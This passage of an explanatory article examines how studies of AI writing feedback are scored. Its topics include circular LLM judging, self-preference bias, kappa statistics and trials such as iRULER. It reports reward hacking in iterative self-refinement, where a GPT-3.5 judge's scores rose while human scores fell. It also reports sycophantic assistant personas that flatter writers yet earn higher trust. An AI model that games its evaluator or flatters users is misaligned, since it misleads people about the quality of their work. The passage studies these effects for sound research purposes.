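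Suppose a tool gives the student's abstract 62 points, and she revises until it gives 80. If the researchers report the 18-point gain as their result, their scoring is circular, because they have mostly shown that she can raise the tool's score.

It can also happen when the writer never sees a score, if the feedback and the judging use the same model or rubric. For example, a model that is wrongly biased toward ending every paragraph with a summary will recommend summaries in its feedback, then give the text a higher score when the writer adds them.

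Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, produced the effect with no human revising the text. They took 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores and advice, another rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays with the same rubric. The first copy's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are old, so the effect may differ in size with current tools.

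Pan and colleagues also had a separate instance of GPT-3.5 score each version without access to the earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the human ones even though the model and rubric were the same, so much of the inflation seems to have come from the shared conversation. Running the final scoring in a new session would remove that cause, but the judge's scores could still be biased toward certain kinds of text.

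Researchers have studied this mostly as self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models on requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer broke a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to miss the failure if the answer was their own. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

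Other results are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), LLMs judged sets of story constraints, which have no prose style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source of each set. But labels, whether true or false, raised the scores of sets marked as the judge's own and lowered the scores of the others.

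These findings would be compatible if judges respond to style as well as to names. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that LLMs share a preference for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, using a judge from another company would not solve the problem, because the group that accepted the most AI sentences would have an advantage with any LLM judge.

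### The same model on both sides

iRULER is exposed to this problem, because GPT-4.1 wrote the feedback and the edits and also judged the revised essays. The rubric-based judge was the same scorer, with the same rubric and instructions, that two of the three groups had used while revising. The text-based judge was the scorer that the general-comment group had used. Bai and colleagues averaged five runs of each judge for every essay, which evens out random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

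The results may be partly circular. The two groups that saw the rubric score gained over four points more when scored by the rubric-based judge than by the text-based one, while the general-comment group gained the same on both. About four points of the full system's 14.6-point lead over the general comment may therefore have come from people writing to satisfy the rubric, or the rubric may have helped them fix problems that the text-based judge missed.

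The full system still led by 10.6 points on the text-based score, which its users never saw. This result is encouraging, though both judges used the same model and criteria.

### What the tutors checked

Bai and colleagues recognised that their scores might reflect a match between text and model, so they asked two English tutors to rate 96 of the 192 revised essays. The tutors had five and eight years' experience and did not know about the different versions of the tool. They both rated the same 24 essays and divided the other 72 between them.

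For the total score, agreement with the tutors was 0.88 for the rubric-based judge and 0.76 for the text-based one. On single criteria, the rubric-based judge's agreement ranged from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use, meaning grammar and sentence structure.

These figures are quadratic weighted kappas. This statistic compares two raters' disagreement with the disagreement we would expect if their scores were unrelated. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one:

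kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

In an invented example, a tutor and an LLM judge score 20 essays from 1 to 3:

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor gives 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Tutor gives 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Tutor gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |

The tutor and the judge differ by one level on five essays and never by two, so the observed disagreement is 5 × 1² = 5. The number of essays expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 20. For example, we would expect 5 × 6 ÷ 20 = 1.5 essays with a 1 from the tutor and a 3 from the judge. Over the whole table, we would expect 10 essays that differ by one level and 2.75 that differ by two. The expected disagreement is therefore 10 × 1² + 2.75 × 2² = 21, and kappa is 1 − 5 ÷ 21, or 0.76.

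*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows the usual convention, in which kappa values from 0.4 to 0.6 show moderate agreement, values from 0.6 to 0.8 show substantial agreement and higher values show almost perfect agreement. But kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose two raters score 20 essays and both give 18 of them a 2. Each rater gives one of the remaining essays a 3 and the other a 2, but they choose different essays for the 3. They agree on 90% of the essays, yet kappa is about −0.05. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) therefore also reports how often two scores are within one point of each other.

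A judge that works on one kind of text may fail on another. When Bai and colleagues compared their scorer with existing expert scores for 640 learner essays, kappa for the total score was 0.68, well below the 0.88 from the two tutors. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), every model's agreement with human raters on university students' essays was close to zero, ranging from −0.04 to 0.02.

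### Why agreement on scores is not agreement on gains

A judge can have a high kappa and still compare two groups unfairly. Suppose ten of the 20 essays in the example come from writers who saw explanations and ten from writers who did not, and the tutor gives both groups an average of 2.0. The judge scored three essays too high and two too low. If the three are all from the explanation group and the two all from the control group, the judge's averages are 2.3 and 1.8. The judge's scores now differ by half a level between groups when the tutor's do not, but kappa is still 0.76 because it is calculated without using the essays' groups.

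The most important gap in iRULER's validation is that Bai and colleagues report only the agreement across all the essays, not the tutors' average rating for each group. They could have compared those averages, because the tutors rated equal numbers of essays from all three groups. If the tutors also preferred the full system's essays, that would be much better evidence than the 0.88 agreement.

A further problem arises when writers start from different drafts. Good writers tend to score well both before and after revising, and a judge can agree with a tutor about who the good writers are without agreeing about who improved. If the two raters' scores are equally spread and their errors are independent, then:

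agreement on gains = (agreement on scores − correlation between drafts) ÷ (1 − correlation between drafts)

If the raters' scores correlate with each other at 0.88, and first-draft scores correlate with final-draft scores at 0.80, the raters' estimates of the gains correlate at only (0.88 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.40. Bai and colleagues largely avoided this loss of agreement by having everyone revise the same four essays, so that differences in the final scores were also differences in the gains.

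### A trial with 354 students

Two studies from 2026 measured writers' revisions of their own drafts. Neither tests explanations as such, but their scoring methods would suit an experiment that did.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes a trial in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The FeedbackWriter system checked each first draft against the instructors' rubric, which had items such as recognising that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes. For each item, GPT-4o found the relevant sentences, judged whether the draft met the requirement and suggested a comment. The assistants could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. In the other condition, they had the same rubric and a collection of past comments, but no AI. Each assistant worked under one condition for the first assignment and switched for the second.

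The same GPT-4o procedure then scored the first and final drafts by marking each rubric item as met or missing. The researchers used these scores instead of the assistants' own grades, which varied widely between assistants. To check the scorer, an expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 essays, and the scorer matched 84.6% of the expert's 2,100 verdicts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched only about one percentage point more.

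With AI suggestions, average scores rose from 47% to 69%, and without them from 50% to 67%. The two groups did not start level, which matters because weaker drafts tend to catch up. In the researchers' model, a first draft that was 10 points better led to a final draft that was only 5.6 points better. We would therefore expect students who start three points behind to finish 1.7 points behind, a gain of 1.3 points that has nothing to do with the feedback. Adjusting for the first draft removes this advantage:

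final score = constant + b × first score + effect of the condition

The estimated effect of the AI suggestions was 5 percentage points (p < 0.001) in the model, which also allowed for differences between assignments, students and assistants. The paper gives the effect size as 0.50 standard deviations. Dividing 5 points by the 17-point standard deviation of the final scores gives only about 0.3, so the reported figure was probably calculated with a smaller measure of spread.

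The scoring was circular, since GPT-4o gave students credit for adding what GPT-4o had found missing. This is less worrying than in iRULER, because the instructors wanted those points in the essay and the comments were mostly questions, which students had to answer themselves. But the scorer is 84.6% accurate, so it gets about five of an essay's 35 items wrong, and the effect is only about two items. If the errors favoured the AI condition even slightly, they could explain part of the result.

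Students also took a test on the economics, which graders marked by hand without knowing each student's condition. Scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Because the test measured knowledge rather than writing, this result neither contradicts nor supports the essay scores.

### Four assistants, equally good emails

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) separated the judge from the feedback more carefully. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from an AI assistant and revised it by hand. The assistant was not allowed to rewrite the draft.

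All the assistants ran on GPT-5.4-mini, with one of four personas. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement, the mildly and strongly sycophantic personas flattered the writer, and the baseline had no persona instructions. A different model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored each draft separately from 0 to 5, using the rubric for an email task in the TOEFL English test. The scoring was blind to the persona and to whether the draft was the first or the last.

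Both models come from OpenAI, so the judge might have favoured changes that a related model suggested. But the same model gave feedback to all four groups and the writers typed every change, so any such preference would probably have helped all the groups about equally.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
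| Normalized edit distance | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Average gain in score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Adjusted final score, compared with baseline | +0.03 | – | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The final quality of the emails did not differ by persona after adjustment for the first draft and the task (p = 0.959), although people with the objective assistant added about eight more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one (p = 0.018). Researchers who measured only the amount of revision could have concluded that the objective assistant worked better.

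The confidence intervals suggest that no persona was more than about 0.2 points better than the baseline. That is small on a five-point scale, but the average gain was only 0.3 points, so a difference half as large as that gain is still possible. The emails were also fairly easy for these participants, 64% of whom rated their English as advanced. Every participant had an assistant, so some or all of the gain may have come from rereading the draft.

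Users' opinions of the personas differed much more than the emails did. The opinions came from 200 other people, who had discussed topics such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, they gave the objective assistant 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Naveed and Fain did not ask the email writers to rate their assistants, so we don't know whether those writers disliked the objective feedback. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of text quality.

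### Fairer ways to score a revision

Raters should not know which group a text came from, or which draft is the revision, because they may expect the revision to be better. Pan and colleagues shuffled all the versions of their essays and made sure that no rater scored two versions of the same essay.

Researchers can also show raters both drafts and ask which is better. For *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), three linguists judged whether each revised document was worse than the original, equally good or better. This comparison measures improvement directly, and raters may notice an improvement too small to raise a score from 3 to 4. To keep the raters blind, researchers can show the two drafts in random order without saying which came first.

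Using several raters makes the average more reliable. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.6, three raters together have a reliability of 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.82. Pan and colleagues used three raters for each essay.

Researchers who can't afford to have people score every text can use an LLM judge for all of them and have people score a sample from each group. Suppose the judge scores the explanation group 8 points higher than the control group on average. In the sample, it scores the explanation group's texts 5 points higher than people do, and the control group's texts 1 point higher. The judge's bias therefore adds 4 points (5 − 1) to the lead, and the best estimate of the real lead is 4 points (8 − 4). The sample has to be large enough to estimate the bias well.

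Only the writer can say whether the text still means what she intended. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". After Claude Haiku edited the grammar, the essay said that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns a doubt about the technology into a plan for adopting it. A rater who saw only the edited version might well have given it a higher score.

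In a separate experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that those who relied heavily on an LLM were more likely to say that the essay was not in their voice. But writers may not notice a change of meaning in a text that reads well, especially just after accepting the edits. Researchers could ask writers to state their main claim in one sentence before opening the tool, then show them that sentence beside the final draft and ask whether the two still match. This requires people to work on their own writing. The iRULER participants revised strangers' essays, so they could not have answered the question.
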